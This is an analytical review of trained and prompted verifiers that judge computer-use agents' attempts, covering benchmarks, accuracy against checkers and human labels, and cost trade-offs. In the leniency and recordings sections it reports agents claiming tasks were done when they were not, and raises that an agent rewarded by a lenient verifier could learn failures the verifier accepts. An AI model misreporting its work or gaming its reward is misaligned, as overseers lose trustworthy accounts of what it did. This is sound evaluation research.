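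The smaller models give stronger evidence of transfer. The 1-billion-parameter Judge improved by 16.75 points on MobileWorld and 21.75 on WebArena-Verified, far too much to be chance. However, it may have gained a lot just by learning to finish with a valid answer rather than by checking better, since an unresolved or unreadable verdict counts as a mistake. Before training, it did worse than a coin toss on web attempts, matching the checker on only 40.5% of them.

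None of the verifiers did well on WebArena-Verified, where the highest score was 62.8%. One reason may be that a Judge that sees screenshots and a list of actions can't observe everything the benchmark checks. According to *Evaluation*, a page of ServiceNow's documentation for the benchmark, every task tests the agent's structured final response, and many also test network events. A second page, *Network event based evaluation*, explains that the network test checks the actual requests rather than how the page appears.

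Wang and colleagues don't report what share of the attempts in this test succeeded, or separate rates for wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. If 62% of the web attempts failed, a verifier that rejected every attempt would do about as well as the best Judge. They used attempts by five agents, three of which had also supplied training attempts, and don't give separate results for the two new agents.

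### Where the gain came from

On OSWorld, the 4-billion-parameter Judge agreed with the checkers on 73.7% of attempts before training, 79.4% after SFT and 82.0% after RL. About two thirds of the gain came from SFT, which trained the Judge to imitate 1,270 traces. After SFT, the Judge outscored its teacher, Kimi-K2.6, which reached 75.9%, probably because the filter had removed the teacher's wrong verdicts from the training data. RL added 2.6 points, mainly on verdicts that used the Probe. For a developer with little computing power, SFT on filtered traces looks like the better place to start.

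Much of the improvement doesn't depend on interaction. Without the Probe, the trained Judge agreed with the checkers on 74.1% of attempts, about the same as the untrained Judge with the Probe. Allowing two rounds of probing raised this to 82.0%, with most of the increase coming from the first round. The benefit of interaction may be smaller than those eight points, because a Judge without a Probe can't follow up when it is uncertain, and each uncertain verdict counts as wrong, whereas a forced guess would sometimes have been right.

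The size of the Probe made almost no difference. With Probes of 35, 9 and 4 billion parameters, agreement was 82.0%, 82.7% and 82.1%.

Wang and colleagues also looked at 33 OSWorld attempts in which the recording didn't show the decisive evidence but the Probe could still reach it. They classified the Probe's actions under two Judges.

| Probe actions | Prompted GPT-5.4 | Trained 4B model |
|---|---|---|
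| Aimed at relevant evidence | 47.6% | 61.9% |
| Aimless scrolling or waiting | 16.2% | 5.5% |
| Repeated visits to the same place | 19.8% | 13.6% |
| Dead ends | 25.4% | 21.7% |

The trained Judge clearly wrote checks that were easier to act on. This could reflect a general skill or familiarity with the task. If the Judge saw the Presenter Console task many times in training, it had many chances to learn which menu holds the setting. Repeating this analysis on the phone or web tasks would help distinguish between these explanations.

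The trained 4-billion-parameter Judge's more focused checks also used 48% to 60% fewer Probe tokens than those of GPT-5.4 with worked examples, depending on the benchmark. These counts leave out the Judge's own tokens, because different models split text differently and have very different prices. Wang and colleagues argue that including them would increase the advantage over GPT-5.4. That is reasonable for the price of a verdict, but it leaves out the cost of training, and the RL stage alone ran on 16 GPUs.

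### Learning the checkers' habits

The OSWorld test used the same checkers as the training, so the trained Judge could raise its score by learning their mistakes. Epoch AI, a research group, reviewed every task in OSWorld and found serious errors in about 10% of them. In one spreadsheet task, the user asks to zoom out "a little bit" because the cells are too big. The checker accepts any lower zoom level, including an unusable 10%. A careful verifier would lose a point in the test for rejecting that result. If the task also appeared in training, the Judge would have earned a reward for accepting it.

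Checkers can also be too strict. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes about two months of work on some 300 reported problems, which the team fixed mostly by changing the checkers. One task asks for double line spacing in the first two paragraphs of a document. An agent can reasonably change the spacing of the empty line between them or leave it as it is, but a checker that accepts only one of these results marks the other as a failure.

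The 4-billion-parameter Judge improved most where the test used the same checkers as the training, which fits this explanation but fits familiarity with the software equally well. GPT-5.4 and the other prompted Judges were not given comparable training on these labels in the experiment, so some of the 8.27 points may reflect OSWorld's peculiarities rather than better judgment. Nobody relabelled the attempts by hand, so we don't know how much.

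### Training an agent on the verdicts

Wang and colleagues then used the verifiers to train another agent, a 4-billion-parameter model, on 206 OSWorld tasks that each involve a single application. They trained it three times from the same starting point, with rewards from a different verifier each time: the passive ZeroGUI, prompted VeriCUA and trained VeriCUA. The table gives the number of tasks the agent solved at least once in four tries, calculated from the published percentages.

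| Source of the reward | Single-application tasks (206) | Multi-application tasks (74) | All tasks (280) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 110 | 13 | 123 |
| ZeroGUI | 112 | 15 | 127 |
| VeriCUA, prompted | 113 | 15 | 128 |
| VeriCUA, trained | 115 | 17 | 132 |

With the trained verifier, the share of tasks solved rose from 43.9% to 47.1%. The results are in the order one would hope for, but the trained verifier's lead over the prompted one is four tasks out of 280. With one training run per verifier, a different random seed could easily change that lead. The study doesn't include a run rewarded by OSWorld's own checkers, which would have shown how much improvement was possible.

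Wang and colleagues present the 74 multi-application tasks as held out, and the agent never trained on them. The Judge, the trained verifier, probably did, since its 280 training tasks equal the total of those 74 and the 206 tasks used to train the agent. The agent's score on the 74 tasks is still valid, because the Judge supplied rewards only on the other 206. But the Judge had probably been trained on those 206 tasks too, which made judging them easier than judging a developer's new tasks would be.

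According to the logs from these runs, the Judge rarely tried to interact. The trained Judge tried to use the Probe for 4.3% of verdicts and the prompted one for 5.7%. This is consistent with a reward schedule that favours stopping, though a weak agent's failures may also be easy to see on screen without interaction. The experiment therefore mostly compared two passive verifiers.

During these runs, the trained verifier agreed with the checkers 81.4% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the prompted one. This 3.6-point gap is less than half the gap on the OSWorld test. The trained verifier was much less likely to reject a success, with a false-negative rate of 4.6% versus 10.0%. It also left fewer verdicts unresolved (0.4% versus 1.9%), and a smaller share of its requests failed to reach the Probe (3.2% versus 16.6%).

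Wang and colleagues don't report how often each verifier wrongly accepted attempts that the checkers marked as failed, but their other figures imply a minimum. The trained verifier disagreed with the checkers on 18.6% of attempts. Wrong rejections can account for at most 4.6 percentage points of that, and unresolved verdicts for 0.4, so the verifier wrongly accepted at least 13.6% of all attempts. The same calculation gives at least 10.3% for the prompted verifier, so training may not have reduced wrong acceptances.

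Some of these apparent wrong acceptances were probably correct. Sun and colleagues examined the 28 OSWorld attempts that their own verifier had accepted but the checkers had rejected, and estimated that the checkers were wrong about 18. If the proportion were similar here, the trained verifier would be considerably more accurate than its agreement with the checkers suggests, and the prompted one might be too.

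## Trained verifiers tested against human labels

VeriCUA's scores measure agreement with checkers, even when the checkers are wrong. Human labels avoid this problem but cost far more. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, July 2026) released 1,019 human-labelled attempts by computer-use agents and two trained verifiers, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, whose names give their sizes in billions of parameters.

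### How people labelled the attempts

Annotators explored the software and wrote about 1,500 instructions, then colleagues screened them and kept about 800. Agents built on Claude, Gemini, Kimi and Qwen models attempted these on live websites, an Android emulator, and Ubuntu and Windows machines containing ordinary files and applications. Some runs lasted 100 steps.

An automatic filter removed runs spoiled by crashes or blocked websites, leaving 1,128. Three annotators independently read every screenshot, action and stated thought in each run, and agreed unanimously on 75% of the runs. Two senior reviewers settled the rest together. They also discarded 109 runs with quality problems, leaving 440 successes and 579 failures. The labelling took about 800 hours. The labelling rules were deliberately strict in counting a correct answer as a failure if the agent supplied it from memory without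 checking it on the computer. The verifiers' instructions contain the same rule.

Any two annotators agreed on 83.3% of attempts. If their mistakes were independent, each was right about 91% of the time. A verifier that scores around 90% against the final labels would then be about as accurate as one annotator.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues tested 27 general-purpose models with one fixed prompt. Each model received the last five screenshots and the full text of the agent's actions and reasoning, and had no tools. Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest at 89.7%, followed by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 at 89.5%.

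The scores fell sharply on a subset of 284 hard cases, most of them attempts on which the annotators had disagreed. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 69.7% and the average model 52%. Because 70% of the hard cases are failures, always answering "failure" would have matched the best model's accuracy. The high share of failures also makes the models look worse than they are, since most of them accept too many failed attempts. The 27 models average about 60% on balanced accuracy, which is the mean of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught. A verifier that always returns the same answer would get 50%.

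### Leniency and the agent's own account

Across all the models, wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections by three to one, and by about two to one among the strongest. The most common mistake was accepting a task that the agent had left incomplete. In one case, the agent never ran the `git status` command the user had asked for, but the record read as if the job were done. Andrade and colleagues found the same tendency in earlier models.

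Sun, Cheng and colleagues write that accepting incomplete tasks accounts for at least 48% of every model's mistakes. Leniency is common, but GPT-5.2 is an exception in their own table. Its error rates imply that it wrongly rejected about 119 successes and wrongly accepted only 45 failures, which contradicts their claim.

They also conclude that models rely more on the agent's account than on the screenshots. Removing all the text about actions and reasoning lowered accuracy by 7.2 points on average and changed 22.7% of verdicts. Choosing different screenshots moved accuracy by less than half a point and changed 5% to 7% of verdicts, no more than rerunning the same model with some randomness did.

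I would not read this as proof that models believe the agent over the evidence of the screen.

The deleted text included the list of actions, which is itself evidence. Deleting only the agent's reasoning lowered performance by 1.8 points, so the reasoning helped the models more than it misled them. A direct test would change only the agent's closing claim.

In *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad et al., 2025), experts labeled 1,302 attempts at web tasks, and none of the 12 prompted verifiers tested reached 70% precision. In one attempt, the agent failed several times to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had succeeded. A verifier repeated the claim and accepted the attempt.

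### Labelling the training data without people

Human labeling took 800 hours per thousand attempts, so it wasn't feasible for a large training set. Sun, Cheng and colleagues instead had several strong models judge each training attempt, and used their findings about the 27 models to decide which verdicts to keep.

| Finding | Choice for the training data |
|---|---|
| Strong models fail on the same attempts, so a vote among the top three beat the best one by only about a point | Discard attempts on which the models disagree, rather than take a vote |
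| Any single model would pass on its own leniency | Use several models and vary the screenshots they see |
| Verdicts depend mainly on text | Train on written reasoning as well as verdicts |
| Wrong acceptances are the main error | Collect many real failures, and train further on the ones that fool the verifier |

The OS-Shepherd-100K corpus includes an attempt only if the verdicts on it were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest models dissented. About 85% of the attempts met both conditions. The corpus contains 96,600 training examples from about 70,000 attempts, some of them from public collections.

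About a quarter of OS-Shepherd's Ubuntu and Windows instructions are synthetic, as are a tenth of its web instructions. On Windows, for example, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote new instructions based on two or three consecutive steps of an earlier attempt. OS-Shepherd therefore mainly tests synthetic labels and reasoning, and only partly tests synthetic tasks.

The paper includes no human audit of the corpus, but its other figures suggest that when two of the top models agree, they are both wrong roughly 4% of the time. This estimate follows from each model being wrong on about 10% of the human-labelled attempts and the kappa between them being about 0.71.

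*CUARewardBench* (Youtu-Agent Team, 2025), a set of 272 desktop attempts with human labels, provides a more direct check, though with older, weaker models. Three verdicts from two models agreed on about 178 attempts, and about 15 (8%) of those unanimous verdicts were wrong. The better model alone was wrong on 18% of all 272 attempts. Requiring agreement makes labels more accurate, but partly by discarding the difficult attempts.

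### Two stages of training

In the SFT stage, the models learned to reproduce a written explanation and a verdict. The researchers used Gemini 3.1 Pro's explanation unless it was missing or contradicted the label, in which case they used another model's explanation that agreed with the label.

The RL stage used about 3,100 attempts, mostly failures that the fine-tuned model accepted in its default answer but sometimes rejected when sampled repeatedly. These attempts produce the mix of correct and wrong verdicts that GRPO needs within each group. The model judged each attempt eight times, each time earning a reward of 1 for a correct verdict in the right format, 0.1 for a wrong verdict in the right format, or 0 for a response in the wrong format. Repeated judging leaves a recording unchanged, whereas it can change VeriCUA's desktops.

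Selecting attempts where the model contradicts the label can also select mislabeled ones. Sun, Cheng and colleagues inspected cases and attributed the model's errors to the cases being truly difficult. The risk is probably modest here, since lenient models are unlikely to agree that a success is a failure.

SFT produced most of the gain in accuracy. RL mainly made the verifier stricter, so that it caught more failures and rejected more successes.

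### Scores beside the prompted models

The table gives results for both trained verifiers, the Qwen models they started from, and four prompted models.

| Verifier | Accuracy, full set | Successes accepted | Failures caught | Accuracy, hard cases | Balanced accuracy, hard cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 76.7% | 98.9% | 59.9% | 39.4% | 55.9% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 86.1% | 86.6% | 86.0% | 60.2% | 61.9% |
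| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 82.2% | 92.4% | 74.5% | 51.1% | 60.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 85.6% | 85.0% | 86.2% | 62.7% | 64.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.0% | 96.6% | 79.8% | 57.0% | 65.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.9% | 90.2% | 86.2% | 61.6% | 61.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.5% | 91.8% | 87.8% | 67.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.7% | 91.1% | 88.9% | 69.7% | 69.7% |

Training helped the smaller model a lot. If an agent succeeds one time in five, then at the error rates on the full set, 38% of the attempts that the untrained 9-billion-parameter model accepts would be real successes, compared with 61% after training and 67% for Claude Opus 4.8.

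The larger model's accuracy on the hard cases rose by 11.6 points, but its balanced accuracy rose by only 4 points. Most of the hard cases were failures, so much of the accuracy gain came from the model becoming less lenient. A different prompt might have achieved some of that shift. Sun, Cheng and colleagues suggest explicitly telling models to check that the task is complete, but they leave this to future work.

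The claimed 30- to 60-fold saving compares OS-Shepherd-9B with the two most accurate models. Judging the full set costs about $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $45 with GPT-5.5 and $86 with Claude Opus 4.8. For a modest RL run with 51,200 verdicts, the costs are about $68, $2,300 and $4,000. The $1.36 is an estimate from market prices for models of similar size and excludes the cost of labelling and training.

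The trained verifiers compare less favorably with Gemini 3 Flash, which costs $2.02 for the full set, has higher accuracy there, and has higher balanced accuracy on the hard cases than either of them. OS-Shepherd-9B is still the better choice for a developer who mainly wants to avoid accepting failed attempts, because for the agent that succeeds one time in five, 54% of the attempts that Gemini 3 Flash accepts would be real successes. But the cost saving over a prompted model of similar quality is about a third rather than 97%.

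Sun, Cheng and colleagues also tested the verifiers on OSWorld, AndroidWorld and WebArena, whose tasks and attempts they had kept out of training. They compared the verdicts with those of each benchmark's own checkers rather than with human labels. OS-Shepherd-9B agreed with the checkers more often than every general open model tested, including one about 44 times its size. On these benchmarks, training mainly made the verifier stricter. It caught more failures but recognised somewhat fewer successes, so balanced accuracy was roughly unchanged. On OSWorld, some of the attempts counted as caught failures may have been successes that the checkers wrongly rejected.

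### Can a student exceed the models that labelled its data?

A model trained on other models' verdicts can in principle become more accurate than any of them if the verdicts are filtered first. The filtered labels are wrong 4% of the time, which is less often than the verdicts of any one model that helped produce them.

The OS-Shepherd results don't show a student outperforming its main teacher, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which supplied most of the explanations in the corpus. OS-Shepherd-35B scores 2.3 points below Gemini on the full set and 1.1 points above it on the hard cases, where the lead amounts to three attempts out of 284. Model size doesn't seem to be the limit, since the larger student did no better than the smaller one on the full set. The agreement filter is a more likely cause, because it removes the attempts on which strong models disagree, and those are the ones that could train a student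 to judge correctly where some of its teachers fail.

Other trained verifiers also grade about as well as their teachers. *WebSTAR* (2025) describes StepRM, a 7-billion-parameter model that learned from OpenAI's o4-mini to grade single steps and matches its grading quality. VeriCUA's trained Judge surpassed its teacher, but its training data was filtered by OSWorld's checkers. A student seems to need an outside source of truth like these checkers to clearly surpass its teacher, and for open-ended tasks that source may have to be people.

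### The World State Model

An earlier verifier had such a source but still performed slightly worse than its teacher. *SEAgent* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that learns unfamiliar software by practising on model-generated tasks. Its attempts are judged by a trained verifier, the World State Model, which uses the screenshots from a whole attempt to determine whether it succeeded and identify the first wrong step.

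The training data came from 43 OSWorld tasks in the Chrome browser. GPT-4o judged attempts by two agents, and the researchers kept the 860 judgments that matched OSWorld's checkers. They added 1,000 pairs of screenshots taken before and after an action, each with GPT-4o's description of the change.

On AgentRewardBench, the World State Model's precision was 71.6%, compared with 72.1% for GPT-4o. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the World State Model's starting model, scored 25.4% when given every screenshot and 64.1% when given only the last. The World State Model scored 73.9% and GPT-4o 74.6% when measured against the checkers across OSWorld's applications. Sun, Liu and colleagues conclude that training on Chrome alone taught the World State Model patterns of judgment that transfer to other software.

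The World State Model did much worse in an independent test, *CUARewardBench*, whose attempts come from seven agents and ten kinds of software. It judged 54.8% of attempts correctly, while the model it was trained from, given the same prompt, judged 59.6% correctly. The trained model's precision was still respectable at 70.0%, but it accepted only 20.1% of the successful attempts, compared with 50.4% for the starting model. SEAgent's tests reported precision and how often rejections were correct, but not the share of successful attempts accepted.

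The narrow training data that the Youtu-Agent Team blames can't be the whole explanation, because the model didn't improve on Chrome either. The published figures imply that the trained model and its starting model each judged 21 of the 30 Chrome attempts correctly, with the trained model accepting fewer successes. The training seems to have increased the model's strictness more than its accuracy, though 30 attempts are too few to rule out a modest gain.

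The team also tested GUI-OWL, a family of models that other developers had trained to operate computers. As a verifier, the 7-billion-parameter version beat the general model it was built from by 6 to 10 points, depending on the prompt. The 32-billion-parameter version did about 2 points worse than its starting model and wrote much shorter reasoning. Specialised training can apparently weaken some of the reasoning that a capable model needs for verification. The best verifier tested was GLM-4.5V, a larger general model, which scored 82.0%.

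WebJudge-7B, a verifier trained on web attempts, also did well on familiar tasks and less well on others. On a set of live web tasks, *WebRetriever* (2026) reports that it agreed with people 87.2% of the time, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o and 87.0% for o4-mini using the same procedure. On AgentRewardBench, *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) reports a precision of 75.7%, between GPT-4o's 73.7% and o4-mini's 82.0%.

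Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, then tested that verifier on 931 human-labelled phone attempts. It was less accurate than all 30 combinations of prompt and general model in their main comparison, the weakest of which scored 76.4%. Several of those models are newer and larger, so the verifier's narrow training isn't the only possible cause. OS-Shepherd's corpus covers the web, phones and desktops, which may be why its results hold up better across platforms.

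### Recordings made in advance

In all of these tests, the verifiers read finished recordings and could not inspect the computer. OSReward's annotators also judged from the record, so they and a verifier could both miss a failure that left no trace in it, and the verifier's mistake would then be scored as correct. In one attempt in *CUARewardBench*, the agent had to compress an image to under 600 KB, but no screenshot shows the file's size.

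Giving a verifier more evidence can help more than training it. *WebRetriever* reports that a prompted method using Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with people 97.0% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the trained WebJudge-7B on the same live web tasks. The prompted method also reads the requests the browser sends to the website, but its model and procedure differ too, so the requests may not account for the whole gap.

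The agents in these recordings were also not trained with the verifiers that judged them. OS-Shepherd-9B accepts 14% of the failures in OSReward. If a developer used it to reward an agent, that rate could rise as the agent learned to produce the kinds of failure the verifier accepts.

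## What verification costs and what agent builders use

Cui and colleagues suggested training a dedicated verifier to save resources. The potential savings depend on the price of each verdict from a prompted model and on how many verdicts a developer needs.

### The price of one verdict

To reach a verdict, a model reads and writes tokens, and screenshots make up much of what it reads. Interactive verification also occupies a live machine, and every verdict takes time. Cui and colleagues measured some of this resource use for Claude Sonnet 4.5's attempts at OSWorld tasks, and the table gives averages per verdict.

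| Method | Steps | Images | Output tokens | Agreement with checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZeroGUI (recording only) | – | 14.1 | 832 | 77.2% |
| VAGEN without live tools | 6.4 | 5.4 | 532 | 78.5% |
| VAGEN | 17.4 | 11.9 | 1,218 | 83.1% |
| ProRe | 25.2 | 24.2 | 1,923 | 80.2% |

VAGEN is more accurate than ProRe and uses fewer resources on every measure. It also uses fewer images than ZeroGUI, because it retrieves only the screenshots it needs. When Cui and colleagues removed its text tools, the shell and Python, VAGEN used 18.7 images per verdict instead of 11.9, presumably because one command can replace several screenshots of a file or a settings page.

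These counts understate the cost of any verifier that works in steps, because they seem to include each image only once, while an agent normally sends its recent history to the model again at every step. If VAGEN's images build up evenly and it keeps at most ten in context, the model processes roughly 100 images per verdict. Discounts for repeated input reduce the cost, but reading still accounts for most of it. Wang, Wu and colleagues found that an agent working on their simulated computers read about 4.1 million tokens per task and wrote about 20,600, a ratio of 200 to 1.

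Sun, Yu and colleagues also found that their prompted verifier used 39,200 tokens and took 97 seconds per verdict on phone tasks. About half of that time went to writing the checks and a third to evaluating the results. Querying the phone took only a few seconds, so a faster model would help much more than a faster phone.

When it had only OSReward's recordings to work from, the same verifier used 345,000 to 378,000 tokens per attempt, about ten times as many as three simpler methods combined. With Gemini 3 Flash, it raised accuracy on the hard cases from 57.0% for a single call to 70.4%. On the full set, accuracy rose only from 87.0% to 87.2%, which is hardly worth the cost. A developer could save most of the money by using the verifier only on doubtful attempts, if a cheap first pass can identify them.

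Delay matters most in RL, where the agent can't learn from an attempt until its verdict arrives. Cui and colleagues' training run needed about 96,000 verdicts. At 97 seconds each, producing them would take one machine 108 days, or 100 machines about 26 hours, in addition to the time the agent needs.

### When a trained verifier pays for itself

Suppose it costs F to build a dedicated verifier, and a verdict costs c_p from a prompted verifier and c_t from the trained one. The trained verifier breaks even after

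N* = F / (c_p − c_t)

verdicts. With hypothetical costs of $20,000 to build it, $0.30 per prompted verdict and $0.01 per trained one, N* is 20,000/0.29, or about 69,000. A run of 96,000 verdicts would then save $27,840 and leave the developer $7,840 ahead. Costs that both verifiers share, such as renting the same machine for the same time, cancel out. A trained verifier can also save on the checking itself, as VeriCUA did by using about half as many Probe tokens as GPT-5.4.

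The result is less favourable with real prices. Sun, Cheng and colleagues put the cost of their trained OS-Shepherd-9B at about $1.33 per thousand verdicts. The next table keeps the hypothetical $20,000 but uses their prices per verdict.

| Prompted alternative | Cost per 1,000 verdicts | Verdicts to break even | Runs of 96,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $84 | 241,000 | 2.5 |
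| GPT-5.5 | $44 | 467,000 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $2 | 31 million | about 320 |

Each of these verdicts comes from a single reading of a recording, so they cost far less than interactive ones. The last row is only a rough guide, because the saving is less than a tenth of a cent per verdict and the trained model's price is an estimate. Still, a developer who is happy with Gemini 3 Flash has almost no financial reason to train a replacement.

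A developer can also make a prompted verifier cheaper without training anything. Trivedy, Broekhuizen and colleagues tested this for LangChain, which makes agent-building tools, and Harvey, a legal AI company (*Designing Efficient Verifiers for Legal Agents*, 2026). An agent attempted 40 legal tasks with 2,348 pass-or-fail criteria, about 59 per task. The usual method makes a separate model call for each criterion and resends the agent's work each time. Judging all of a task's criteria in one call cost about a tenth as much. Switching from a frontier model to the open model DeepSeek v4 Flash made verification 60 to 1,000 times cheaper.

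In the hypothetical example, cutting the cost of a prompted verdict tenfold, to $0.03, would raise the break-even point from 69,000 verdicts to a million. A 60-fold cut would make the prompted verifier cheaper per verdict than the trained one, so training would never pay for itself.

Some of these savings come at the expense of accuracy. The reference labels in the legal test were the verdicts of Claude Opus 4.7, judging one criterion at a time. DeepSeek passed 10.7% of the criteria that Opus had failed, or 15.6% when it judged them all at once. A prompt that made it break each criterion into parts lowered these rates only to 9.5% and 14.2%. Claude Haiku 4.5, another cheap model, passed 48.4% of the criteria that Opus had failed. Since Opus may be wrong too, the figures measure how well a cheap model imitates an expensive one. (GPT-5.5 agreed with Opus on 95.7% of the criteria.)

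### What belongs in the fixed cost

The $20,000 has to cover generating the data as well as the training run. Data can be cheap or very expensive to generate, depending on how carefully a developer tests it. VeriGen's tasks cost about $1 each, whereas Wang, Wu and colleagues' generator read an average of 69.8 million tokens per accepted task, or nearly 24 billion tokens for 341 tasks.

Human labels for a test set are another large cost. Labeling 1,019 attempts for OSReward took about 800 hours, or 47 minutes each. At that rate, 200 attempts would take about 157 hours, or around $8,000 at a hypothetical $50 an hour. With 200 labels, a measured accuracy near 90% would have a margin of error of about four points either way, which is enough to distinguish a good verifier from a bad one but not to settle a difference of two points.

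The verifier may also need retraining as agents and software change. If H is the cost of the human test set, R the cost of one retraining and k the number of retrainings, the formula becomes

N* = (F + H + kR) / (c_p − c_t).

If the test set costs $8,000 and two retrainings cost $5,000 each, the first example breaks even at about 131,000 verdicts instead of 69,000, so the run of 96,000 no longer covers the cost. A careful developer would also test a prompted verifier on human labels. The test set cost, H, then applies to both options and cancels out, which lowers the break-even point to about 103,000 verdicts, still more than the run needs.

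### What accuracy is worth

The break-even formula does not account for differences in verifier accuracy, but a more accurate verifier can be worth a higher price. Best-of-N sampling gives a simple way to estimate how much higher. Cui and colleagues derive the agent's success rate with N attempts at a task.

Let p be the probability that an attempt succeeds and a the verifier's accuracy, which they assume is the same for successes and failures. The verifier accepts an attempt with probability

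α = pa + (1 − p)(1 − a),

where the first term covers successes it recognises and the second covers failures it lets through. It rejects an attempt with probability β = 1 − α. There are then two cases:

- With probability 1 − β^N, the verifier accepts at least one attempt. The system picks an accepted attempt at random, and that attempt is a real success with probability pa/α, which is the verifier's precision.
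- With probability β^N, the verifier rejects everything. The system picks any attempt at random, and it is a success with probability p(1 − a)/β.

Multiplying and adding gives

P(N) = (pa/α)(1 − β^N) + p(1 − a)β^(N−1).

An agent that succeeds on 30% of attempts and makes eight attempts would have a final success rate of about 54% with a verifier accuracy of 0.74 (α = 0.404, precision 55%), and about 65% with an accuracy of 0.82 (precision 66%). These accuracies are roughly the levels of agreement that VeriCUA's 4-billion-parameter Judge reached on OSWorld before and after training, so under these assumptions training the Judge would raise the agent's success rate by about 11 percentage points. A perfect verifier would raise it to 94%, and one that gave random verdicts would leave it at 30%.

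More attempts can't make up for a poor verifier, because the success rate approaches the verifier's precision as N grows. In both examples, eight attempts come within about a point of that limit. Four attempts with the better verifier give a 57% success rate, which is higher than eight attempts give with the worse one. If the agent's attempts cost much more than the verdicts, halving the number of attempts could save more money than using a cheaper verifier. Cui and colleagues saw a similar effect in practice, where five attempts with VAGEN did as well as eight with the other methods.

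The assumption of equal error rates matters because two verifiers can both be right on 82% of this agent's attempts while making different mistakes. A strict verifier that accepts 60% of successes and about 9% of failures would raise the agent's success rate to 68%. A lenient one that accepts 95% of successes and about 24% of failures would raise it to 63%. The strict verifier does better in best-of-N because it needs to accept only one successful attempt out of eight.

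The formula also assumes that attempts are independent and that every task is equally hard. If an agent always solves 30% of its tasks and never solves the others, its success rate is also 30%, but no verifier can improve it. A verifier that accepts a near-miss in one attempt will probably accept it in others too, so real gains are likely to be smaller than the formula predicts.

### Builders who did not train a verifier

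Agent builders' choices are weak evidence about which kind of verifier is better, since few builders publish results for the option they rejected. A team may have chosen a verifier only because it suited the labels and software they already had. The reasons builders give are still informative.

The *NorthCUA Technical Report* describes a prompted agent that evaluates other agents' attempts. It receives the request, the success criteria and a compact view of the attempt's record. It can retrieve particular steps and saved files, run read-only shell commands, or open the application on the machine that the evaluated agent used. To check an exported PDF, for example, it would confirm that the file exists and compare its contents with the source spreadsheet. The team chose this design because they had to judge a growing variety of tasks, many of which had no checking program. The evaluator also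 reuses the tools built for the agents, which keeps its fixed cost down.

Besides a yes-or-no verdict, the evaluator reports on the quality of the process, its efficiency, side effects, the cause of any failure and the evaluator's own uncertainty. The team needs this detail to pick training examples, so that it can require short attempts for one dataset and keep attempts with useful recoveries for another. Training a verifier to do all this would require labels for each kind of judgment. For RL, however, NorthCUA uses executable checkers.

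Wang, Wu and colleagues split the work in much the same way. They use an agent that inspects the simulated computer only while they are building tasks, where it helps expose faulty checkers. The finished checkers then supply the rewards for RL. They say the agent can be costly, but the number of verdicts can't be the whole reason, because at this scale the agent would have given about as many in training as it did in building the data. The RL run used up to 64 training steps with eight tasks per step and four attempts per task, which makes 2,048 attempts, or up to three times that with extra sampling. Building the data took six attempts at each of the 341 accepted tasks, which makes 2,046, before counting rejected tasks and revisions. Still, once a checker has passed the agent's inspection, there is little reason to use a slower verifier in training.

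Some developers make the question so easy that a small untrained model can answer it. *Controllable and Verifiable Tool-Use Data Synthesis for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains models to call software tools in a simulated environment called COVERT. It starts from tasks with a known correct tool call and answer, then makes them harder, for example by adding irrelevant tools or hiding the result in a long log. Four of the six kinds of change leave the correct answer the same, and a program can check the model's answer by matching it against the correct one.

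The other two kinds change what the agent should do. If a request for a share price returns only "Connection error", the agent should report the failure instead of inventing a price. Qwen2.5-Instruct-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model used without further training, judges these cases. It receives the correct tool call and a label for the behaviour to look for, so its decision is narrow. After RL, a 14-billion-parameter agent's score for recognising when no tool applies rose from 69.3% to 81.2%. That suggests the rewards were good enough to learn from, although Xu, Li and colleagues have not yet systematically compared the small model's verdicts with human ones.

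### Trained verifiers in use

OpenAI trained its Codex models to review code as well as write it. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) is unusual in comparing the trained reviewer with a prompted one. People rated the reviewers' comments on recent changes to popular open-source projects. Given only the changed lines and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the whole codebase and the ability to run code, it found more important problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training for code review improved both results further.

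The trained reviewer is the same model that writes the code, rather than a small, cheap one, so training improved its judgment but did not lower the price per review. By October 2025 the system was reviewing more than 100,000 outside code changes a day, enough to justify a high fixed cost. At that rate, a fixed cost of $20,000 spread over a year comes to about a twentieth of a cent per review.

Trębacz and colleagues also count a cost that the break-even formula leaves out, the reader's time. They want comments that maximise

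P(correct) × C_saved − C_human verification − P(incorrect) × C_false alarm.

Suppose a missed bug wastes an hour, checking a comment takes five minutes and a false alarm wastes ten more. A comment is then worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If each false alarm counts as an hour instead, because developers start to ignore the tool, the threshold rises to 54%. This is why OpenAI accepts that the reviewer will miss some bugs, but tolerates false alarms in the automated checks that score code during training, to catch more mistakes.

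Authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is a good sign that the comments are useful, but an author can act on a wrong comment, and the figure doesn't count the bugs the reviewer missed.

OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, also uses a small trained verifier. Its *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026) describes a model that scores an attempt in about a second, fast enough to use while a person is waiting. The team tested it on software bugs that the agent fixed in some attempts but not others. Choosing the highest-scoring of eight attempts solved 73.8% of the bugs, compared with 57.9% for a random choice. Accepting the first attempt whose score passed a threshold worked about as well and needed an average of only 1.35 attempts instead of eight, so most of the saving comes from running the agent less often.

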